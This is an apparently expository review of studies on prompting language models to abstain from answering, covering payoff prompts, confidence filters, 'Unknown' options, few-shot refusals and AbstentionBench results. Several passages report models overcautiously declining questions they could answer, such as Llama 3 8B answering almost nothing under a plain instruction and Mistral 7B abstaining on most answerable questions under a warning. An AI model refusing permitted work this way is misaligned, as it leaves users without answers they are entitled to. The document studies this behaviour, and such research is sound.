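The prompt lowered risk for every model, but seven in ten of the answers Qwen3 still gave were wrong. On TriviaQA, where the models know more, the prompt made much less difference. GPT-5 mini's risk fell from 14.5% to 13.6%, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 14.8% to 15.6%. Coverage stayed between 83.5% and 98.1% for all five models.

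### A plain instruction and a confidence filter

A simpler prompt lets the model reply "I don't know" and then asks for a best guess, without mentioning payoffs, norms or confidence. Llama 3 8B answered almost nothing on PopQA under this plain instruction. GPT-5 mini answered 29.0% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70.4%. Over-abstention therefore varies widely between models and is not confined to old or small ones. GPT-5 mini correctly answered about 46% of the questions when asked directly, so even if every answer it gave under the plain instruction was right, it must have withheld answers to more than a third of the questions it had answered correctly. Gemini answered about as many questions under the plain instruction as under the full prompt.

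Zong and colleagues also built a confidence filter from a prompt that asks for a confidence figure but announces no payoffs. They ranked all the answers, best guesses included, by stated confidence and released the top ones until coverage matched that of the full prompt. On PopQA the full prompt separated right from wrong better than the filter for Gemini and Llama, and the filter did better for GPT-5 mini. They found the same split on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 harder factual questions:

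| Model and method | Coverage | Risk | Errors withheld | Correct answers withheld | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain instruction | 15.7% | 82.2% | 85.4% | 75.7% | 0.097 |
| GPT-5 mini, filter | 73.6% | 84.6% | 29.1% | 6.6% | 0.225 |
| GPT-5 mini, full prompt | 73.6% | 87.1% | 27.6% | 16.8% | 0.108 |
| Gemini, plain instruction | 61.8% | 67.5% | 43.0% | 25.3% | 0.177 |
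| Gemini, filter | 82.6% | 70.5% | 19.7% | 11.3% | 0.084 |
| Gemini, full prompt | 82.6% | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.8% | 0.092 |
| Llama, plain instruction | 0% | none given | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Llama, filter | 47.6% | 93.3% | 52.8% | 46.7% | 0.061 |
| Llama, full prompt | 47.6% | 90.8% | 54.0% | 26.7% | 0.273 |

The questions are so hard that the differences in discrimination depend on few correct answers. At the same coverage, GPT-5 mini gave about 113 correct answers with the filter and 95 with the full prompt, while Llama gave about 32 with the filter and 44 with the prompt. The 95% confidence intervals on risk are two to three points either way, so no matched pair differs clearly on risk. Gemini's two matched results are practically the same, and the plain instruction discriminated better than either, though at lower coverage.

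The spread of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence may explain why its filter did well. On PopQA, the confidence of its answers varied over much of the range, while its withheld guesses clustered around 0.3. GPT-4o mini put most of its answers between 0.9 and 1.0, including many wrong ones. A filter can only rank answers whose scores differ, so it can rank GPT-5 mini's answers more finely. The researchers did not run the matched comparison on GPT-4o mini, which would have been a good test of this explanation.

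### Removing parts of the prompt

The first version of the paper, released before the matched comparisons, tested parts of the prompt with GPT-5 mini on PopQA. When the prompt stated the payoffs but didn't ask for confidence, coverage fell to 29.8% and risk to 24.3%. Asking for confidence without stating the payoffs gave 86.0% coverage and 48.7% risk. With both, but still without the norms, coverage was 67.9% and risk was 41.0%.

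Zong and colleagues conclude that payoffs push the model to abstain and that asking for its confidence keeps it from abstaining too much. Calculated from their figures, the discrimination measure is about 0.37 for payoffs alone, 0.40 for payoffs with confidence, and only 0.16 for confidence without payoffs. The two payoff prompts therefore separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well and differ mainly in how much the model answers.

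Asking for a confidence number has a surprisingly large effect on how often a model answers. The plain instruction and the confidence prompt have nearly the same wording apart from that request, yet GPT-5 mini answered 29.0% of PopQA with the plain instruction and 86.0% with the confidence prompt. Perhaps a model withholds fewer answers when it can attach a low number to them. A developer who adds a confidence field to a prompt for monitoring may therefore also change how often the model refuses.

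Zong and colleagues also tested the norms separately. Risk was 41.8% with no norms and 35.5% with all five, and each norm alone lowered it to between 36.5% and 39.5%. "Do not make assumptions without evidence" lowered risk the most, but it also raised the error rate over all questions, best guesses included, from 55.5% to 61.4%. The call to honour reason and clarity, which has little to do with abstaining, lowered risk to 38.3%. Zong and colleagues argue that the differences between norms show more than a general effect of adding instructions. However, they did not test an irrelevant instruction for comparison, and any solemn list of principles might make a model more cautious.

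### Do the numbers matter?

A model that weighed the payoffs would answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold set by those payoffs. Zong and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward for a correct answer at +1. The table shows GPT-5 mini's coverage on PopQA beside the implied threshold. Where the prompt didn't state a reward for abstaining, the threshold is based on a reward of zero.

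| Wrong answer | Abstention | Threshold | Coverage without norms | Coverage with norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not stated | 0 | 87.8% | not tested |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.7% | 66.0% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 76.4% | 67.7% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73.7% | 67.2% |
| −1 | not stated | 0.5 | 84.8% | not tested |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% | 56.4% |
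| −1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 60.5% |

When wrong answers carried no penalty, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the threshold for answering by the same amount but cut coverage by only three percentage points. Payoffs with the same threshold also produced different behaviour. At a threshold of 0.8, the model without norms answered 73.7% of questions when errors carried no penalty and 68.2% when they lost a point. It also answered more questions at a threshold of 0.8 without a penalty than at 0.6 with one. With the norms and a penalty, coverage was slightly higher at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.6, although a higher threshold should reduce coverage.

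The pattern suggests that the model responded to whether the prompt mentioned a penalty or a reward for abstaining, and barely to its size. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 changed little. This is correct behaviour because the threshold stays the same, but a model that ignored the figures would behave the same way.

More extreme payoffs make the departure plainer. Zong and colleagues raised one of the three figures a hundredfold and left the others alone, again without the norms:

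| Correct / wrong / abstain | Threshold | What the payoffs call for | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.7 | answer above 70% confidence | 67.9% | 41.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.014 | answer almost everything | 74.2% | 43.8% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.994 | answer almost nothing | 68.4% | 41.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | 20.5 | never answer | 42.8% | 28.3% |

At a threshold of 20.5, abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned only 1, so abstaining was always the better choice. The model answered 43% of the questions anyway. Its coverage was half a percentage point higher when an error lost 100 points than when it lost one. With the 100-point penalty, it would have scored about −28 points per question, compared with +0.4 for refusing every question. These figures come from the paper's first version. The revised version reports 56.4% coverage under the ordinary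 payoffs, but that figure is for the full prompt with norms, and the correct one from the payoff grid is 68.9%.

The ordinary payoffs show a similar shortfall. GPT-5 mini earned 4,823 points on PopQA with the norms and 3,383 without them, and Zong and colleagues count the higher total in the norms' favour. Replying "I don't know" to all 14,267 questions would have earned 5,707. The answers GPT-5 mini gave were right 64.5% of the time, but beating abstention required more than 70%.

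The loss comes from obscure facts. On the third of PopQA questions whose subjects have the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, the full prompt earned 2,331 points, compared with about 1,900 for refusing everything. On the least-viewed third, it earned only 845. GPT-5 mini abstained more on rare facts, but it still answered too many, given that it would have got 71% of them wrong.

This shortfall could arise because the model overestimates its chance of being right, or because it estimates that chance well but fails to compare it with the payoffs. Its stated confidence was too high, but overconfidence cannot explain why it answered when abstaining was worth 40 points. Zong and colleagues also found no sharp cut-off at 0.7 in their main setting, where the model answered across much of the confidence range.

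### Separating the arithmetic from the question

To find where the reasoning fails, Wu, Tam and colleagues tested six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and the model could refuse by choosing the letter N.

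In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could never gain by answering, however confident it was. The models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. In the opposite setting, where a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, they still refused some questions.

The researchers then replaced the question with a gamble, worded in 100 different ways, in which the model picks one of four boxes under the same payoffs or declines to play. When picking a box had no expected gain, the same models declined 93% to 99% of the time, so they could evidently make the right decision when the chance of winning was fixed at one in four. Wu, Tam and colleagues attribute the gap between the gamble and real questions to the difficulty of combining skills, since a real question requires the model to answer, estimate its confidence and compare expected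 scores in one go. Part of the gap may also come from habit, because the prompt opens by asking the model to answer the question and training has rewarded it for doing so. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

If the problem is combining the steps, separating them should help. In prompt chaining, the model answers in one call, rates its confidence in another and decides whether to answer or refuse in a third. A single-call version lists the same steps in one prompt. The table gives scores averaged over the six models, as a fraction of the points for answering every question correctly. Refusing every question scores 0.

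| Prompt | MedQA, +1/−8 | MMLU, +1/−8 | GPQA, +1/−8 | GPQA, +8/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Payoffs and steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Stating the payoffs or listing the steps in the prompt barely helped when wrong answers carried a large penalty. Running the steps in separate calls helped a great deal, but the average score reached that of refusing every question only on MMLU, and it fell far short on GPQA. Separate calls slightly lowered scores when the penalty was small and the best policy was always to answer.

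The models' replies show part of the reason. Given a confidence of 0.95 and payoffs of +1 and −8, one model calculated a positive expected score and answered. Another noted that the possible loss was larger than the possible gain and refused, without multiplying either by its probability. Prompt chaining led models to calculate the expected score more often.

Chaining can't correct a bad confidence estimate. On GPQA, GPT-4o got about 52% of the questions right when asked directly. With separate calls, it scored −0.05 when an error cost 8 points, close to the zero it would have scored by refusing every question. When an error cost 4 points, it scored −1.12, so it must have answered a large share of the questions. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.89 in the first setting and 0.8 in the second. One explanation is that the model often rated its confidence between 0.8 and 0.89 but was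 right only about half the time. In that case, it would have applied the payoffs correctly to a bad estimate.

These models are two years old, but GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, was little better at adjusting to the size of a penalty. Zong and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Jiawei Wang and others, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, as evidence that models often fail to change how much they abstain even when the penalty varies widely. None of these tests covers the largest models of 2026 at full reasoning effort, which may do better.

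The last step is arithmetic, and a rule outside the model can do it. Zong and colleagues tried this as an extension of their prompt. They collected stated confidence on a set of questions whose answers had been checked and considered 101 cut-offs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each cut-off they calculated an upper limit on the error rate among the answers that would pass, such that all 101 limits hold together with 95% probability. They then chose the lowest cut-off whose limit was below the error rate the operator would accept. For GPT-5 mini, with payoffs of +1 and −1 and an acceptable error rate of 30%, the procedure released answers with a stated confidence of 0.76 or more.

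The operator chooses the error rate directly, and the model does not have to account for payoffs. That error rate is guaranteed only if later questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. Stating payoffs and norms in the prompt still helped somewhat, since it usually made medium-confidence answers more accurate.

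## Example answers and an "unknown" option in the prompt

GPT-5 mini abstained more when the prompt offered points for abstaining, but the number of points made little difference. This raises a doubt about prompted abstention in general. A prompt might lead the model to use some internal sign of uncertainty, or it might only add another possible reply, which the model gives at some rate regardless of what it knows.

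### Adding "Unknown" to the options

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests three low-cost commercial models on the same questions with and without an "Unknown" option. It uses 500 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, FLD (computer-generated logic puzzles) and FOLIO (logic problems written by people), ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some facts, with half the answers true and half false. The other four are multiple-choice with four options: ARC (school science), MMLU, MedQA and LogiQA (reasoning questions from Chinese civil-service exams).

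| Question set | Model | Right without "Unknown" | Right with "Unknown" | "Unknown" chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| FLD | GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| FLD | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| FOLIO | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| FOLIO | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |
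| LogiQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.4 | 69.2 | 3.6 |
| LogiQA | GPT-5.4-nano | 50.6 | 50.2 | 5.6 |
| LogiQA | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 69.7 | 68.1 | 7.4 |

On the true/false sets, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of questions on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On the four-option sets, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time.

Uncertainty alone can't explain this contrast. Allowing for lucky guesses, GPT-5.4-nano could correctly answer roughly a quarter of the FLD questions and a third of the LogiQA questions, yet it chose "Unknown" about twelve times as often on FLD. Small format changes don't explain it either. Rewriting the true/false questions with lettered options changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" within the list changed it by at most 4.1.

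### Replacing the word

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The abstention rate hardly changed, shifting by 2.5 points on average and 6.2 at most. One model's response described choosing "'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the presence of the extra option, rather than its meaning, triggers abstention.

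The control is weaker than it looks, because the instruction above the options still asks whether the conclusion is "true, false, or undetermined". A model given the options True, False and Triangular can infer that "Triangular" means undetermined. A cleaner control would have kept the original "true or false" instruction and added "Triangular" to the options.

Adding an "Unknown" option also changes the logic problem, because the prompt no longer guarantees that the facts settle the conclusion. A model that looks for a proof and finds none can reasonably answer "False" with that guarantee and "Unknown" without it. In one published case, the premises state that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The conclusion to judge is that Jack is an iPhone. The dataset's answer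 is False, because Jack must be human and so can't be a phone if "either ... or" rules out both. GPT-5.4-nano argued only that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone, and abstained. Ling and colleagues count this reasoning as reaching the right answer, but it shows only that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, not that it is false.

### What the abstentions had to do with knowledge

The models did distinguish problems that have a definite answer from those that don't. Ling and colleagues tested them on 600 further problems from FLD and FOLIO whose facts leave the conclusion open. The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of these, compared with 34.5% of the problems with a definite answer.

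When a model had abstained on a problem with a definite answer, they also asked it again and made it choose between true and false. It was right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model either can solve a problem or guesses at random, it could solve about 32% of the problems on which it had abstained (2 × 0.66 − 1). The follow-up message probably raised this figure, because it told the model that the problem "can be reasoned out" and that it should pay more attention and overcome the limits of its ability.

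Ling and colleagues call GPT-5.4-nano on FLD the clearest case of abstention that doesn't reflect genuine uncertainty, because it abstained on 69.4% of the questions but had answered 61.9% correctly without the "unknown" option. But when forced to answer the questions it had withheld, it got only 52.5% right, no better than chance. On FLD, the model with the highest abstention rate was mostly declining questions it would have guessed on.

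The fall in accuracy also doesn't account for the errors that abstaining prevented. Averaged over the true/false sets, the models gave wrong answers to about 21% of questions without the option and 6% with it. Coverage fell to 65.5% and risk to about 9%. If we treat the forced replies as best guesses, the models abstained on about 66% of the questions they would have got wrong and 28% of those they would have got right, a discrimination of 0.38. That matches GPT-5 mini on PopQA under payoffs without norms, though the questions are very different. The option makes models abstain far too often on these problems, but they still abstain more often on questions they would get wrong.

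### Instruction tuning

Ling and colleagues trace the habit to instruction tuning, the supervised training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used a logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into the word probabilities the model would give if that layer were the last. In the open model Olmo-3-7B, adding the "Unknown" option raised the log-odds of that answer against the other two, mostly in the last 8 of 33 layers. At the final layer, the log-odds rose by 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 in the base version and 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base.

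The comparison is flawed because the researchers gave the base model plain text and the other two models a chat format. Even so, the base model's rise of 5.4 means that some of the effect existed before any tuning.

A second test compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes. In the two smallest, each point of accuracy that tuning added on FLD came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the abstention gap between base and tuned versions mostly closed, partly because larger base models chose "Unknown" more often. Tuning therefore explains abstention best in small models. Ling and colleagues hypothesize that the training data includes both questions nobody could answer and questions the model merely failed to answer, and that training rewards "Unknown" on both, but they did not examine the data.

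Training can also make abstention depend on an instruction in the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

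Ling and colleagues acknowledge that testing only a few models and datasets limits how far their figures generalize. They also disclose that a partner company hosted the commercial models on its own machines, and that these hosted versions performed very differently from the public ones, so the figures in the table may not hold for the models customers use.

### Stricter wording and step-by-step reasoning

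*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan et al., 2024; published at COLING in January 2025) varied the instruction but kept the "unknown" option fixed. Its test set, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions from PopQA, MMLU and a new set on Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. Each question has five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half the questions, the researchers replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one, which made "I Don't Know/None of the above" the right choice.

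They compared a plain prompt with one that warns of "extreme negative impacts" from wrong answers and tells the model to choose the combined option at "the slightest suspicion" that it doesn't know. They also ran both prompts with a request to reason step by step. The table covers the 1,000 MMLU questions. Each cell gives the model's abstention rate, in percent, on unanswerable questions and then on answerable ones, calculated from the published rates.

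| Model | Plain prompt | Warning | Step by step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 / 2 | 39 / 3 | 39 / 4 | 59 / 8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 / 5 | 40 / 9 | 34 / 6 | 48 / 14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 / 1 | 9 / 5 | 16 / 2 | 65 / 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 19 / 9 | 71 / 57 | 26 / 18 | 55 / 44 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, the warning and the reasoning each increased abstention on questions where abstaining was correct, and hardly at all on others. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 77.0% to 75.0% with the warning and rose to 80.8% with reasoning. With Mistral 7B, the warning made the model choose the "unknown" option much more often on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and accuracy on answerable ones fell from 46.6% to 26.6%. Llama 3 8B similarly answered almost nothing when simply instructed to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

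Subject matter also affects how often a model abstains on questions it could answer. On Carnatic music, the warning and step-by-step reasoning together raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct abstentions from 33% to 85%, but they also raised its abstentions on answerable questions from 8% to 53%.

A harsher warning, in which the user claims to face prison for the model's mistakes, raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct abstentions on MMLU a little further, to 44.2%, but often did worse than the milder warning on smaller models. The two warnings differ in their threshold for answering as well as in emotional pressure. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses nearly the same threat to test models that read images.

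*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) tests six versions of the instruction, of increasing strictness, on open-ended questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused between 3.3% and 42.3% of the time on TriviaQA, depending on the version. With every version, it refused more often on questions where its wrong answers had low confidence than on those where they had high confidence (the paper calls these high-confidence errors delusions). Under the strictest version, it refused 69.7% of the low-confidence group and 40.3% of the high-confidence group, so it still answered most of the questions on which it had been confidently wrong.

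### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

Abstain-QA's combined option merges "None of the above", which a model can choose by checking and rejecting each listed answer, with "I don't know", which reports a lack of knowledge. Even rejecting the listed answers is difficult for models. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found that performance on MMLU dropped by 30–50% across 28 models when "None of the above" was the correct answer.

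*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the two replies separately on medical questions with 17 models, replacing the correct answer with one of three phrases. On case reports from the JAMA medical journals, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" just over 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Otherwise it picked a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Most of the other models also chose "None of the above" most often and "I need assistance" least often.

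This seems to contradict the finding that "Triangular" works as well as "Unknown". The results probably differ because the logic prompts define the third option, so its label matters little, while the phrases in the medical questions have different meanings.

Guo and colleagues offered models both "None of the above" and "I don't know", and told them to choose "I don't know" when they weren't certain enough to decide. Depending on the dataset, the models chose "I don't know" for only 5% to 9% of questions on average, and chose a wrong answer for 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Only 4 of the 17 models responded to the added "I don't know" option as expected, by moving some doubtful answers to it. Several others, including GPT-5.2, gave more wrong answers on the case reports, though GPT-5.2's increase was about 3 points on 400 questions, which could be chance.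 Step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of choosing "None of the above" by only 2.4 to 8.5 points on average, so the large gains on Abstain-QA do not carry over to every setting.

### Examples of abstaining

A prompt can also teach by example. In few-shot prompting, the prompt gives several questions with answers before the real question, and the model continues the pattern. If some of those answers are "I don't know", they show the model how to word a refusal and give it a sense of which questions to refuse and roughly how often. The prompt's author can easily find questions that nobody could answer, but finding ones that this particular model can't answer requires testing it first, as in building a fine-tuning dataset.

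Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this method in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* Their dataset, SelfAware, has 1,032 questions without a definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 answerable ones. They gave 20 models the question alone, the question with an instruction that "The answer is unknown" is an acceptable reply, or the question after six examples, three of them unanswerable. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

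Examples helped most with davinci, the largest GPT-3 model without instruction tuning, which improved by 27.96% over the bare question. They also narrowed its gap with the instruction-tuned versions, so a prompt can provide some of the benefit of instruction tuning. GPT-4, given only the instruction, scored 75.47% on 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. A model that flagged every question in the full dataset would score about 47%.

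These results are weak evidence of whether a model knows the limits of its own knowledge, since the right reply to a SelfAware question is the same for every model. Part of the gain may also come from wording. The scoring program looked for sentences similar to any of 16 stock phrases, including "The answer is unknown", and the unanswerable examples all ended with nearly those words.

Madhusudhan and colleagues tried five examples on MMLU and concluded that they helped GPT-4 Turbo but hurt Mistral 7B. Their results can also be read as showing an improvement for Mistral. Under the warning, examples cut its abstention rate from 71% to 47% on unanswerable questions and from 57% to 17% on answerable ones. The gap between the two rates roughly doubled, from 14 to 30 points, and accuracy on answerable questions rose from 26.6% to 39.6%. The examples apparently reduced indiscriminate abstention.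 For GPT-4 Turbo under the same warning, the gap stayed at about 35 points.

There is little evidence on how many examples to use or what share of them should be refusals. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested only one number of examples, on two models and one dataset, and call the experiment preliminary. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes prompts with different shares of examples answered "UNANSWERED", but the strength of the instruction also changes, so the effect of the examples can't be isolated. Measuring that effect would require testing several shares of refusals with the same instruction and comparing the results at matched coverage, because a prompt full of refusals could raise abstention simply by making "I don't know" the most common answer in the prompt.

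## Released chat and reasoning models, with and without an instruction to abstain

Testing released models on questions they should decline, without mentioning abstention, shows the habits they learned in training. Repeating the test with an instruction to abstain shows how the instruction changes their behavior. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests with 20 models on 20 datasets. The NeurIPS 2025 version keeps the main findings of the June 2025 preprint.

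### Questions that nobody should answer

The datasets cover six kinds of question that call for abstention:

- The answer is unknown, as with the host of the 2050 Olympics.
- The question has a false premise, as when someone asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds.
- The answer changes over time and may be out of date, such as a television series' current audience score.
- The question is subjective, such as a moral dilemma on which people reasonably differ.
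- The context lacks a fact needed for the answer, as when a passage doesn't mention the thing asked about.
- The user's intent is unclear, as when someone asks when "we" last missed a basketball tournament without naming the team.

Many of the datasets also contain answerable questions, which reveal whether a model refuses everything. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by removing the facts from existing math and science test questions. For example, they would keep the problem "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells a third of them. How many are left?" and add a version that asks only "How many are left?"

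As with SelfAware, the right reply is nearly always the same for every model, so the benchmark mainly measures whether a model detects a defective question. It would count a model as over-cautious for declining to answer "Where was Niels Gade born?", even if the model didn't know the answer.

A second model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each reply is an abstention. Besides "I don't know", abstentions include asking for clarification, correcting a false premise and setting out several views on a subjective question. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of replies. Its instructions include the label showing whether the tested model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Seeing the label could make the judge more likely to find abstention where it is expected, which would make every model look somewhat better than it is. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*,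 a re-implementation in the UK government's library of AI tests, uses the same judge by default.

The main score is abstention recall, the share of questions labeled for abstention on which the model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on those questions.

### Size and general post-training

Larger models had about the same recall as smaller ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models averaged 66% recall at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. Their accuracy on the answerable questions was 70%, 74% and 74%. Cheng and colleagues had found that larger Llama 2 models scored better after fine-tuning, but their questions had answers, and larger models knew more of them. Extra knowledge doesn't help a model answer an underspecified question such as "How many are left?"

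Training a base model to act as an assistant had a larger effect. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a version of its Tülu 3 models after each stage of this training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could measure each stage separately. The table gives averages over the benchmark, in percent. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct or that it has followed an instruction.

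| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 42 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
| After direct preference optimization | 74 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| After reinforcement learning | 75 | 51 | 79 | 66 |

Most of the gain in recall came from preference training at 8 billion parameters, and from the first two stages at 70 billion. The gain varied by kind of question, and on questions with missing context, recall fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues think this may be because the training data contains few such questions. Part of the overall gain may come from training on material similar to the test, since Tülu's training data includes examples from CoCoNot, a collection that supplies several of the benchmark's question sets. Meta's own training raised recall by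 a similar amount or more, from 44% to 66% in the 8B model and from 49% to 64% in the 70B model.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81 | 46 |
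| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B | 80 | 43 |

Both reasoning models were more accurate but abstained much less often. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects for which developers train reasoning models most heavily. The abstract reports an average loss of 24%, which appears to mean percentage points, since abstention recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. Relative to the starting recall, the average drop is about 35%.

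Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to give definite answers, for the same reason that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing. Their figures fit this explanation only loosely. In the Tülu models, the training stage that used such rewards lowered recall by just one or two points. The two models with large drops in recall learned to reason mostly by imitating another model's solutions, which presumably almost always ended in an answer.

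The test procedure may also have contributed. Kirichenko and colleagues gave the reasoning models up to 4,000 tokens to think and then forced them to give a final answer. For s1.1, they added "Final Answer:" to the text at that point, which may well discourage a reply that there is no answer.

OpenAI's o1, which also reasons before answering, didn't show the same loss. It had 66% recall and 80% accuracy, compared with 69% and 75% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in more than whether they reason, but o1's result suggests that reasoning doesn't necessarily destroy a model's ability to abstain.

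Li, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the reward stage more directly in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026). They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 base models on worked mathematics solutions, then tested them on AbstentionBench before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Without an instruction to abstain, recall fell by 3.8 points in the 4B model, 3.3 in the 8B and 2.0 in the 14B. In Llama 3.2 3B, which started out much weaker at mathematics, it fell by 17.2. Reinforcement learning on correct answers therefore reduces abstention, but usually by much less than 24 points.

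Li and colleagues reduced the loss in recall by first training the model to judge which of two worked solutions is more trustworthy. With this added stage, recall fell by 7.4 points in the 3B model and rose slightly in the 14B model.

Letting models reason for longer before answering didn't restore abstention either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more problems, but its recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. For o1, recall on the science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, while on the two mathematics sets it changed by at most three points.

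Reasoning models often expressed doubt in the chain of thought and then gave a definite final answer, which suggests that they sometimes notice the defect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but don't act on it by abstaining. But some of this doubt is only a habit of style. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge count doubts in the chain of thought as abstentions, recall rose and precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and reconsider.

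### What an instruction recovers

To see how much a prompt could recover, Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a long system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's question. It instructs the model to reply "I don't know" when there is too little evidence for an answer, to question false assumptions, to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, and not to offer personal opinions. It also gives a date for the model's knowledge.

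The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues adapted it from one by the researchers who created CoCoNot. Developers may see a smaller gain in practice, because the prompt describes nearly every kind of defective question in the benchmark, and a user's question could be defective in a way the prompt's author didn't foresee.

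Li and colleagues also ran AbstentionBench with and without an explicit instruction to abstain, which measures the instruction's effect on their models. The table shows results for Qwen3 models before any fine-tuning and after the supervised and reinforcement learning stages on mathematics. All figures are percentages, and those for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision, recall and abstention rates.

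| Model | Unanswerable declined, no instruction | Unanswerable declined, instruction | Answerable declined, no instruction | Answerable declined, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 36.9 | 60.3 | 4.2 | 13.5 |
| 4B, after training | 43.2 | 63.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| 8B, base | 33.3 | 54.5 | 4.1 | 10.4 |
| 8B, after training | 47.3 | 61.3 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| 14B, base | 38.7 | 59.5 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
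| 14B, after training | 45.2 | 49.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

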